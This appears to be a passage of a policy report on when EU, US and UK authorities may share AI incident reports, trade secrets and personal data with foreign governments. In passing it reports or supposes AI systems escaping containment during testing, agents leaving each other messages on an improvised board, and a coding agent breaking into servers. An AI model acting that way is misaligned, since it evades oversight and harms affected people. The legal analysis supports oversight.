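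Defenders of strong secrecy usually argue that companies report more fully when they trust the recipient. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" as the reason for the confidentiality rules, although it refers to cooperation between authorities. The argument is plausible for companies too. A developer can complete an incident form without volunteering an embarrassing theory about what went wrong, and will be more guarded if the form might reach a foreign prosecutor. Competition authorities protect leniency statements for this reason.

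There is little evidence yet on how confidentiality affects reporting by AI companies. OpenAI filed no report with the AI Office about the RubyGems incident, even though Article 78 already protected such reports, but it may have believed that the law did not require one. Confidentiality probably affects how much detail a company puts in a report more than whether it files one. An arrangement under Article 78(5) could protect that detail by requiring the foreign regulator not to share the report with prosecutors unless the company consents.

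## When may American and British authorities pass on trade secrets?

An American official who gives a company's trade secrets to another government commits a crime unless some law authorises the disclosure. A few regulators have that authority, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the American AI security institute, CAISI, apparently does not. In the UK, the main obstacle is a judge-made duty of confidence, which a strong enough public interest in disclosure overrides. Some British regulators also have statutory powers to share secrets abroad. The UK AI Security Institute has no such power, so it, like CAISI, depends mostly on the developer's consent.

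### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, binds every officer and employee of the US government. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* shows that it also binds private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one federal exchange programme. Offenders face a fine and up to a year in prison, and they lose their jobs.

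The Act protects much more than trade secrets. The list in the U.S. Code includes a firm's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" and its profits and losses. Almost all of a root-cause analysis would be covered, because it describes how the developer trains and tests its models. Much of the timeline might be covered too. The network addresses that a runaway agent used are less likely to be, since they usually reveal little about the developer's business.

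The Act forbids making protected information known "in any manner or to any extent", which would include sending a confidential email to one British official. But a mistake made in good faith is not a crime. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, the government must prove the official knew that a law, a regulation or official agency policy forbade the disclosure.

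Prosecutions are rare. The Act matters mainly because agency lawyers will not approve a transfer unless they can name the law that authorises it.

### What counts as "authorized by law"

The leading case is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The carmaker Chrysler had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities because it was a government contractor. Relying on Labor Department regulations that allowed it, a defence agency decided to release reports on two Chrysler plants, and Chrysler sued to stop it.

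The Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act if it meets three conditions:

- it is a substantive rule that affects people's rights and obligations, and not just guidance on how the agency works;
- it rests on a power that Congress gave the agency, and Congress can fairly be said to have had this kind of disclosure in mind;
- the agency followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments.

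The Labor Department's regulations did not validly authorize it to disclose trade secrets. One of the statutes it relied on only let departments manage their own records, and the department had not invited comments on the rules.

The US–UK memorandum of 2024 would not authorise sharing either, because it is not a regulation and Congress did not authorise it. An executive order would do so only if it rested on a statute that contemplated disclosure. A binding treaty could authorise sharing if American courts could apply it directly or Congress passed a law to implement it.

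The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but they can ask a court to review the agency's decision under general administrative law, as Chrysler did. Review helps a developer only if it learns of the transfer beforehand, because a court can do little once British authorities have the file.

Sharing trade secrets can raise legal questions even between federal agencies. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered whether a housing-finance regulator could give companies' proprietary data to certain other federal financial regulators. It concluded that the regulator could, because the law authorised those exchanges. Government lawyers will certainly look for legal authority before sending data abroad, since they looked for it even when the data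 stayed within the federal government.

### How the FDA shares with foreign regulators

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Suppose the maker of one tells the FDA that a software update has caused it to miss tumours on scans, and the FDA wants to warn its British counterpart, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, provides the disclosure gateway. FindLaw reproduces the text, which requires the FDA to work through four steps:

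1. **Check the recipient.** It must be a foreign agency that does work comparable to the FDA's, as the MHRA does.
2. **Get two documents.** The MHRA must state in writing that it has legal authority to keep commercial information confidential. It must also promise not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.
3. **Make a finding.** An authorised FDA official must determine either that the company has consented or that sharing would serve public health, for instance by informing the other government about a product's safety. (A third option covers foreign scientists who review material on the FDA's premises.)
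4. **Remove manufacturing trade secrets,** unless the company has expressly agreed in writing to their release.

The FDA can share confidential information over the company's objection if it makes the public-health finding. The procedure can also be quick, because the FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) gives listed officials the power to disclose without asking the head of the agency each time.

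The fourth step is harder to apply to AI than to drugs. FDA rules define a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. A company's method of training its model probably fits that definition, while the model's error rates are more likely to be ordinary confidential information. The FDA could therefore tell the MHRA in which groups of patients the device misses tumours, but it might have to withhold the flaw in training that causes the errors.

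A separate statute, section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, lets the FDA send trade secrets to governments it has certified as able to protect them. The FDA can send complete inspection reports to Europe this way. Apart from inspections, the section covers only drugs that may cause serious harm or death, so it would rarely help with a faulty AI device.

The FDA's partners have committed to report any breach of confidentiality within one day of discovering it, according to the agency's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023). A breach includes sharing the information with another part of the partner's government that has not signed a commitment. So the MHRA could not forward the file to the UK AI Security Institute for a technical opinion unless the institute was covered too. The FDA can stop sharing while it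 investigates a breach, and can propose ending the commitment.

### How the FTC shares with foreign investigators

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. Their answers could help a foreign regulator investigating a child's death.

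The *U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006* allowed the FTC to share trade secrets with any "foreign law enforcement agency". The term covers any foreign government body with power to investigate or enforce the law in civil, criminal or administrative matters, as well as multinational organisations made up of states. Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, clearly qualifies, and the European Commission probably does. The UK AI Security Institute does not, because it has no such power.

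The recipient must certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. It must also show a genuine legal basis for keeping it confidential. The certification can be a prior agreement or a memorandum of understanding, as the FTC's *Access Requests From Foreign Law Enforcement Agencies for Consumer Protection Materials* (2007) explains. A memorandum can therefore satisfy a condition in the statute that authorises disclosure, although it cannot authorise disclosure itself.

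The recipient must also want the material for one of three purposes:

- enforcing foreign laws against fraud or deception, or against practices "substantially similar" to those that the FTC's own laws prohibit;
- enforcing a law that the FTC administers, if sharing would help an FTC case;
- enforcing other foreign criminal laws, if a mutual legal assistance treaty covers the offence and the US Attorney General approves.

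A request about a chatbot company that lied about its safety testing would easily fit the first purpose. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. A foreign agency could argue that failing to contain a dangerous model resembles an unfair practice. It would have some support, because a federal appeals court accepted in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham that the FTC may treat poor cybersecurity as unfair. But the laws the FTC enforces have no close equivalent to the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce a model's risks, so a request from the AI Office might fail.

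The Act excludes material from antitrust cases. It also bars sharing with countries that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism repeatedly.

Besides handing over documents it already has, the FTC may use its investigative powers to collect evidence for a foreign agency that asks in writing, even if the conduct under investigation would be legal in the United States. A foreign regulator with no power over an American developer could obtain the developer's internal records this way. The FTC must consider whether the other agency would do the same in return, whether helping would harm the American public interest, and whether the conduct has injured or is likely to injure many people.

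The public-interest factor gives the FTC wide discretion to refuse. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with European or British rules might break US law. The FTC could raise the same objection to a request from Ofcom about what a chatbot may say to its users.

These powers are also temporary. In 2020 Congress extended them until 30 September 2027, and the FTC has asked Congress to remove the expiry date. The foreign-sharing provision was still in the U.S. Code in September 2026. Any arrangement for AI incidents that relied on it would need a plan in case Congress lets it lapse.

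### Whether CAISI has a gateway

CAISI appears to have nothing comparable. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has general statutory duties to do research and develop standards, including for AI. After *Chrysler*, such general duties are unlikely to authorise officials to give a company's secrets to a foreign government. NIST also has no regulation for CAISI like the FDA's.

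CAISI can still share trade secrets if the developer consents. It has to get that consent either in advance, in the access agreement, or during an incident, when the company's lawyers may be worried about lawsuits.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also backed a bill requiring NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws and vulnerabilities, which would give the government more incident data to share. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that in October Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published an AI safety framework that included federal testing.

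A disclosure gateway would fit naturally in a law of this kind. Congress could copy the FTC's certification and add the FDA's public-health finding, widened to public safety. Congress would be wise to apply the gateway only to information that companies submit after the law takes effect, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted while a statute guaranteed their confidentiality.

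CAISI has been moving closer to the White House. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

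The Trade Secrets Act would still bind those officials after the move, because it covers anything they learned in their official duties. But the move could complicate consent, since a developer that agreed to show its root-cause analysis to CAISI's testers did not necessarily agree to show it to White House staff. Political officials would also be more likely to decide whether a foreign government receives a warning.

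### What the agreements with developers allow

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed the first American agreements in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set out how the institute would get access to major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. FedScoop reported that the institute would work with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on safety, which suggests that the companies expected the two institutes to share at least some results.

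When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the UK institute had tested the model and shared the results with the US institute under the governments' memorandum, MeriTalk reported. This is the clearest public example of the two institutes sharing information about a company's unreleased model. Anthropic announced the sharing in its own blog post and plainly did not object, so the example shows that sharing works when the developer is willing, but not what happens when a developer wants to keep a failure secret.

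It is harder to tell what the current agreements allow. In May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some details:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased;
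- developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none;
- evaluators from other federal agencies may take part;
- the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

NIST said the agreements "support information-sharing" but did not mention foreign governments. It does not appear to have published the texts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiated agreements keep a clause that once let results be shared with the British government. The White House likewise finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August without releasing the document, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

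The legal form of an agreement matters as well as its wording. Federal laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which has its own statutory confidentiality rules. The laboratory may not disclose a trade secret that a company brings to the project. This rule is stricter than the Trade Secrets Act because it has no exception for disclosures "authorized by law". If the project itself produces sensitive information, the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* also bars the government from publicly disclosing a partner's secrets when it uses a licence to the partner's invention.

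If CAISI investigated a model's escape under a CRADA, the developer's training records would fall under the strict rule. CAISI's own findings about how the model escaped would probably fall under the five-year rule, which leaves the director some choice. The director might be able to send those findings to the UK institute, provided they did not reveal the training records.

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and has not said publicly whether its agreements with the large developers are CRADAs. It has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that stays private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems while the models, data or benchmarks remain confidential. If these methods work, a foreign institute might one day check a developer's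 explanation against the developer's logs without receiving them.

### Would sharing more cost the institutes their access?

The main argument for caution is that companies will stop cooperating if the institutes share too much. Thurnherr (2025) makes this argument about the international network of institutes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, so if an institute mishandles it or shares it too widely, they may withhold information in future, and joint work on standards will become harder. Leaks could also help rival states or criminals.

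Thurnherr sorts information into three groups. Institutes should share low-risk material by default, including their definitions of an AI incident. They should decide case by case about material such as evaluation results after a model's release. They should normally keep the third group from the network, although they might share it with individual trusted allies. This group includes detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, which could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. Less detailed reports might still be suitable for the network.

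The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on cases in which a company withdrew. It is also strongest when the sharing surprises the company. Developers evidently do not object to all sharing, since Anthropic publicised the transfer of its Claude results. An institute could avoid much of the risk by agreeing with the developer in advance which foreign bodies may receive which information, and by telling the developer each time it shares something.

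Thurnherr also recognises that companies can withhold information only if the law does not compel them to provide it, so their goodwill will matter less if the institutes gain powers of compulsion. A medical device maker, for example, cannot stop reporting injuries to the FDA because it dislikes the agency's arrangements with Europe. If the Trump task force's demand for reports of security incidents becomes legally binding, fear of losing access will be a weaker reason for CAISI to withhold those reports from its allies.

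Compelling disclosure solves only part of the problem because, as Thurnherr notes, an institute may not know what to ask for. Before July 2026, few officials would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised board.

### Reports held by California and New York

California already requires developers to file reports. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

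Foreign governments are not on the list. A court would probably conclude that the legislature named everyone it meant to include, although a state official could argue that the list does not expressly exclude foreign governments. On the court's likely reading, Canada, for example, would have to get a Californian report through a federal agency. The Trade Secrets Act would bind that agency's staff, and the agency would need its own gateway to pass the report on. The FTC might have one if it obtained the report in an investigation, but CAISI would need the developer's consent.

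A Californian report may also contain little worth sharing. It only has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The company can keep the root-cause analysis, which is the most useful part, so Thurnherr's concern about trust still applies to it.

From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Any government may read the report and use it to spot trends, but it will appear much too late to serve as a warning.

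New York's RAISE Act will apply from the same day. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, and its rules on confidentiality and sharing appear similar, with no express permission to share with foreign governments. Neither state could easily solve this by making a binding agreement with a foreign government, because the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to such agreements. States do sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, but a memorandum could not add a foreign government to the recipients listed in the statute.

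Congress may override both laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If the framework displaced the reporting duties without replacing them, the federal government would lose incident data that it could otherwise request from California.

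### The British duty of confidence

Britain has no general statute like the Trade Secrets Act that makes it a crime for officials to share a company's secrets, although some regulators' own statutes do. The company's usual remedy is a civil claim for breach of confidence. Under *Coco v Clark* (1969), the company must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient got it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used it without permission, normally to the company's detriment.

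Public authorities also owe this duty. In 2012 a senior tax official told two journalists in an off-the-record briefing what he thought of Ingenious Media, a firm that promoted film investment schemes. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the briefing was unlawful. A public body that receives confidential information for one purpose generally may not use it for another, and the tax authority's hope of building good relations with the press did not justify an exception.

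By the same reasoning, the UK AI Security Institute could not pass OpenAI's root-cause analysis to Canada just to strengthen their partnership. It would have a better argument for sharing the analysis if OpenAI had supplied it to help governments contain an incident, since informing an affected government would arguably serve that purpose.

The public interest can also justify disclosure. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish a manufacturer's internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of its breath-testing machines, because drivers might have been wrongly convicted. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the same court held that a psychiatrist was entitled to send the authorities a confidential report on a patient who had killed five people and was seeking a transfer that could lead to his release. The judges stressed that he had told only the people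 responsible for public safety.

Together these cases allow British officials to weigh a secret against danger to other people, which the EU's Article 78 does not. If a model were attacking hospitals in Canada and the UK institute knew how to stop it, a court would be very unlikely to punish the institute for telling the Canadian authorities. The institute should disclose no more than necessary, sending the fix but leaving out the developer's training methods if Canada does not need them. The same defence can defeat a confidentiality clause in a contract, although judges tend to give more weight to an express promise.

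But a defence is less convenient than a gateway, because the official has to judge the public interest under pressure, without knowing whether a court will agree. The developer may also seek an injunction if it finds out in time. For a routine transfer, such as a report on a near miss whose cause has already been fixed, the public interest may not be strong enough to justify disclosure.

### Why the UK institute has no statutory gateway

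The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and as of December 2026 it appears to have no statutory basis. It operates under the government's ordinary common-law powers, which let a department do many of the things a private person can do, such as sign contracts and exchange information. Those powers let the institute share its own test methods, but they do not override a company's legal rights.

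How much the institute can share therefore depends largely on its agreements with developers. The government has published general memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but apparently not the detailed terms of the institute's access to unreleased models. If those terms restrict sharing, the "contracts" limit in the US–UK memorandum applies.

Parliament could give the institute both a legal basis and a disclosure gateway. It has already done something similar for several regulators.

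### British regulators that can share abroad

Two British gateways are most likely to matter for AI incidents. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 covers information that public authorities obtain under many consumer-protection, product-safety and competition laws. Section 114 of the Online Safety Act 2023 covers information that Ofcom holds for its online-safety work.

| | Enterprise Act, Part 9 | Online Safety Act, section 114 |
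|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Authorities such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and local trading standards | Ofcom |
| Who may receive | Overseas public authorities | Overseas regulators that the government has listed in regulations |
| Purpose | Civil enforcement of comparable laws; criminal investigations and proceedings | The recipient's regulation of online services; related criminal cases |
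| Company secrets | Sender must consider leaving out information that could seriously harm a business | Disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence |
| Later use | Only for the purpose of the disclosure | Another use or onward transfer needs Ofcom's consent or a court order |

Part 9 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for an authority to disclose protected information outside the permitted routes. Before disclosing information overseas under section 243, the authority must consider whether the matter is serious enough, whether the other country adequately protects personal data and people's right not to incriminate themselves, and whether the two countries have arrangements for helping each other. The government can block a disclosure if it thinks another country's authorities are better placed to act.

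If a toy with a built-in chatbot told children how to start fires, trading standards officers could use Part 9 to send the manufacturer's test records to a foreign product-safety agency investigating the same toy. They could not use Part 9 to send the UK AI Security Institute's file on a model that escaped during testing, because the institute did not obtain that file under a law that Part 9 covers.

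Section 114 is simpler because the government has already chosen the recipients. The original 2024 list named the European Commission and regulators in Australia, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but no American body.

The investigations into deepfakes generated by Grok show how the section could work. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the platform that hosts Grok, in January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later under the EU's law on online platforms. Ofcom could give the Commission confidential documents from X for that investigation. It is less clear that Ofcom could send the same documents for the AI Office to use under the AI Act, because the section covers only the recipient's regulation of online services. The Commission would need Ofcom's consent before moving the documents from one investigation to the other.

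Ofcom can share only the information it holds, and its powers do not cover every AI system. It has said that the Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but not others, and ministers announced in February 2026 that they would close that gap. A coding agent that breaks into a company's servers would still be outside Ofcom's remit.

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can also gather evidence for a foreign regulator if the government authorises it, much as the FTC can. A foreign consumer authority could ask the CMA for help obtaining documents from a British AI company. If a failure misled no consumers and broke no competition rules, the foreign authority would have to persuade the company or the UK institute to share information voluntarily.

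## When may user conversations and other personal data be sent to a foreign authority?

An EU authority can send personal data to a British authority fairly easily, because the European Commission has formally found that the UK protects such data well enough. It cannot send data to an American agency on the same basis, because the EU–US Data Privacy Framework covers only organisations that certify under it, in practice mostly companies. No European AI authority appears to have agreed with an American one on the safeguards needed to transfer data without such a finding. The remaining routes are the separate rules for police and an exception for important public interests, which suits a single urgent case better than regular sharing. The UK applies a slightly looser test to its own transfers. American law mainly protects American citizens and permanent residents.

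### Where an incident file holds personal data

Most of the personal data in an incident file is in the user conversations and the victims' records, but even the timeline can name the engineer who allowed a test to continue.

Technical indicators are a less obvious source of personal data. The IP address of a home internet connection can identify a person, unlike that of a rented server used by an agent. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because one of its websites had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States without a valid ground for the transfer. An incident file can hold thousands of addresses, so even awards this small could add up.

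Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless one of ten exceptions applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data that reveals such matters only indirectly. A user who tells a chatbot that he has stopped sleeping and hears voices has given it health data. Hospital records may need further permission, because the EU is building a European Health Data Space with its own authorisation rules for exports (Scott, 2026, *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*).

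The GDPR protects only the personal data of living people. If a teenager died after long conversations with a chatbot, her messages are no longer her personal data, although they may contain a lot of personal data about her parents and friends. An authority may therefore be freer to share the conversations in a fatal case than those of a user who survived. National law can extend protection beyond death, as Denmark's does for ten years.

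### Which law binds the sender

Three EU laws govern transfers, and which one applies depends on who sends the data. The laws have the same structure but different article numbers, which causes confusion because "Article 48" refers to a different provision for a national authority than for the AI Office.

| Sender | Law | Adequacy decision | Agreed safeguards | Exceptions | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
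| National authority, such as a market surveillance authority | GDPR | Article 45 | Article 46 | Article 49 | National data-protection authority |
| AI Office | Regulation 2018/1725 | Article 47 | Article 48 | Article 50 | European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) |
| Police and prosecutors | Law Enforcement Directive, as each member state enacted it | Article 36 | Article 37 | Article 38 | National data-protection authority |

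The AI Office's data protection rules follow the GDPR closely, but they let an EU institution rely on an adequacy decision only to carry out tasks within its own competence. The AI Office could send conversations to British authorities to get help with an incident that affected Europeans. It would have a weaker case for sending them if the only purpose was to help the British with their own investigation.

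Police have more freedom to send data abroad. If no adequacy decision or binding agreement covers the recipient, they may still send data if they judge that the recipient offers suitable safeguards. They must tell the data-protection authority about such transfers but do not need its approval. In an individual case, they may also send data to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security.

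When sending data to the United States, police can rely on the EU–US "Umbrella Agreement", which has protected personal data in criminal cases since February 2017. A transfer that complies with the agreement satisfies the EU's transfer rules. If Dutch police found a hospital's patient records on a server that an AI agent had used, they could send the records to the FBI, provided another law allowed the disclosure. They generally could not send them to CAISI, because the Directive requires a recipient that deals with crime. If the data came from another member state, police normally also need that state's prior consent.

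National intelligence agencies are largely outside all three laws, since EU data-protection law does not cover national security.

### Two tests before anything leaves

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, publishes guidance on interpreting the GDPR. According to its *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020), a public authority must first show that the disclosure would be lawful even if the recipient were in the same country, and then find a ground for sending the data abroad.

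The first test, which often decides how much an authority can send, has three requirements. The authority must have a legal basis for the disclosure, the new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the authority obtained the data, and the authority may send only what the recipient needs. For example, if a user talked to a chatbot for four months and the foreign regulator wants to know why the safeguards failed on one evening, the authority should send that evening's messages without the account details.

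For the second test, a lawyer looks first for an adequacy decision, then for agreed safeguards, and turns to the exceptions only when both are missing.

### Does an adequacy decision cover the recipient?

An adequacy decision removes the need for further safeguards, but many of these decisions cover only some recipients in a country. For example, a decision may cover transfers to a company in Tokyo but not to a ministry there.

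| Recipient | Does an EU adequacy decision cover it? |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, until December 2031 |
| South Korean ministry | Yes |
| Japanese ministry | No, only private organisations |
| Canadian government department | No, only commercial organisations |
| CAISI, the FTC or another US agency | No, only certified organisations |
| Australian or Singaporean authority | No decision exists |

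Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein need no adequacy decision because they apply the GDPR themselves. The Commission's confidentiality rules for AI Act information still apply to every recipient, so a developer could object to a transfer to the UK institute even though data-protection law allows it.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the 2015 case in which the Court of Justice set the standard of essential equivalence. In his second case, *Schrems II* (2020), the Court struck down the Privacy Shield, an earlier arrangement for sending data to American companies. The Court found that American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data beyond what was necessary and proportionate, and that Europeans could not complain to any body that offered the guarantees of a court.

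President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and led to a new complaints body, the Data Protection Review Court. The European Commission then found American protection adequate again, but only for organisations that join the Data Privacy Framework. *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) requires these organisations to certify to the US Department of Commerce each year that they follow a set of privacy principles. An organisation is eligible only if the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can investigate it and enforce the principles against it.

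CAISI could not join, because neither body has such powers over a federal agency. The same is true of the FBI.

The framework still affects what American agencies can see. A certified chatbot company may transfer its European users' conversations to the United States, where an agency can demand them under American law. So an American agency that wants conversations with an American chatbot will usually ask the company. It needs a European authority's help mainly to get material the company never had, such as a victim's statement to the German police.

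### The challenge to the Data Privacy Framework

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision and lost in September 2025. His appeal to the Court of Justice rests on four grounds, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) summarises:

- the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave them too dependent on the government;
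- the executive created the review court, so it is not a tribunal that the law established in advance;
- American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority;
- the president may secretly add to the purposes for which they collect it.

The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework at the time.

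A second ground for challenging the framework emerged on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. The European Commission's decision had cited their protection from dismissal as evidence that the FTC was independent. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), a letter dated 31 July, the EDPB's chair asked the Commission to examine whether the judgment affects how the framework works.

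Schrems's organisation, noyb, wants the Commission to withdraw the decision altogether. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision and argues that the EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new case.

Officials on both sides disagree with Latombe. According to Duball, a Commission official told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and does not affect other transfer tools. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, argue that the mechanism for surveillance complaints survives. One reason to agree is that an executive regulation protects the review court's judges, whereas the Supreme Court ruled on limits that Congress had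 imposed on the president. But this also supports Latombe's case, since a president can repeal the regulation.

Latombe's appeal matters more for sharing between governments than the dispute over the FTC does. The FTC's independence is relevant to policing companies. The rules on surveillance and complaints apply more generally to data in the United States. If the Court of Justice found those rules inadequate, a European authority would also have trouble defending an agreement with an American agency.

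### A binding agreement between authorities

Article 46(2)(a) of the GDPR lets a public authority rely on a "legally binding and enforceable instrument" with its foreign counterpart. No data-protection authority has to approve the transfer first. A treaty qualifies if it contains the right safeguards, and the EDPB has drawn up a minimum list. Among other things, the agreement must:

- state the purposes of the transfer and the kinds of data it covers;
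- limit how long the recipient keeps the data;
- let people see, correct and delete data about them, with limited exceptions;
- exclude onward transfer as a rule, and otherwise normally require the sender's express permission and the same safeguards from the next recipient;
- provide independent supervision and a way to complain;
- give access to a court, including for compensation, or an equally effective substitute such as binding arbitration.

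The restriction on onward transfer also covers other agencies in the recipient's own country. If the AI Office sent conversations to the FTC under such an agreement, the FTC would normally need permission before showing them to CAISI. The agreement can make exceptions, for instance to save a life or to comply with a court order, but it must state them explicitly.

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to exchange information but attaches none of these safeguards to that duty, so the parties would have to add them in a separate instrument.

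Transparency may be the most awkward requirement for governments. The authorities must publish the agreement, or at least the clauses that protect personal data, with redactions where necessary. An unpublished memorandum, like the US–UK one of 2024, could not meet this condition. The sender must also tell people that it has passed on their data, unless an exception applies, for example because contacting them would take disproportionate effort. That exception is plausible for a stolen database of two million customers, but much less so for three users who had psychotic episodes.

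### The securities regulators' arrangement

Authorities that cannot sign a legally binding agreement may use an administrative arrangement under Article 46(3)(b) of the GDPR. A data-protection authority must authorise the arrangement after the EDPB has given an opinion. The EDPB prefers a binding agreement if the recipient's law does not already give Europeans rights and remedies, because those protections would otherwise depend entirely on a non-binding promise.

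The main precedent comes from financial supervision. Securities regulators need each other's help to catch insider traders who use accounts abroad, and the evidence is mostly names, bank records and phone logs. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, European regulators needed a new legal basis for sending this evidence abroad. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' global association, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafted a single text that regulators anywhere could sign.

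The arrangement went through the approval procedure in a few months. The EDPB's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) came out in February. National data-protection authorities then authorised their countries' regulators to use the arrangement. ESMA is an EU body, so it needed a decision from the EDPS under the rules that also bind the AI Office. In that decision, the EDPS (2019) reasoned that the transfers might be too frequent and too large for the exceptions, so ESMA had to provide safeguards.

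The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Administrative Arrangement* (2019) reproduces the text of the arrangement. Regulators protect the data through national laws, regulations and their own internal policies, so a country does not have to copy the GDPR to take part. People can ask for access to their data and have errors corrected. Ronco and Farmer (2019) explain in *EDPB Issues First Opinion on Administrative Arrangements Under the GDPR* that a regulator needs prior written consent to pass data to a third party, and that someone whose data it mishandles can seek compensation.

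Regulators have used this text. ESMA's *Draft RTS on cooperation arrangements under Art 26 of MAR* records that ESMA and fourteen national authorities had signed it. BaFin, the German regulator, considers it necessary for lawful exchanges with supervisors outside Europe, according to its *IOSCO administrative arrangement for the transfer of personal data* (2020). Other authorities joined later without a new negotiation. Mauritius, for example, signed in September 2021, according to AXIS Fiduciary's *FSC signed the Administrative Arrangement for the transfer of personal data*.

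AI authorities could copy the structure. Ireland's market surveillance authority and a Canadian agency might sign a similar text, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission would authorise. If the Canadian agency later wanted to give an Irish user's conversations to the police, it would ask the Irish market surveillance authority for consent. The AI Office would need its own authorisation from the EDPS.

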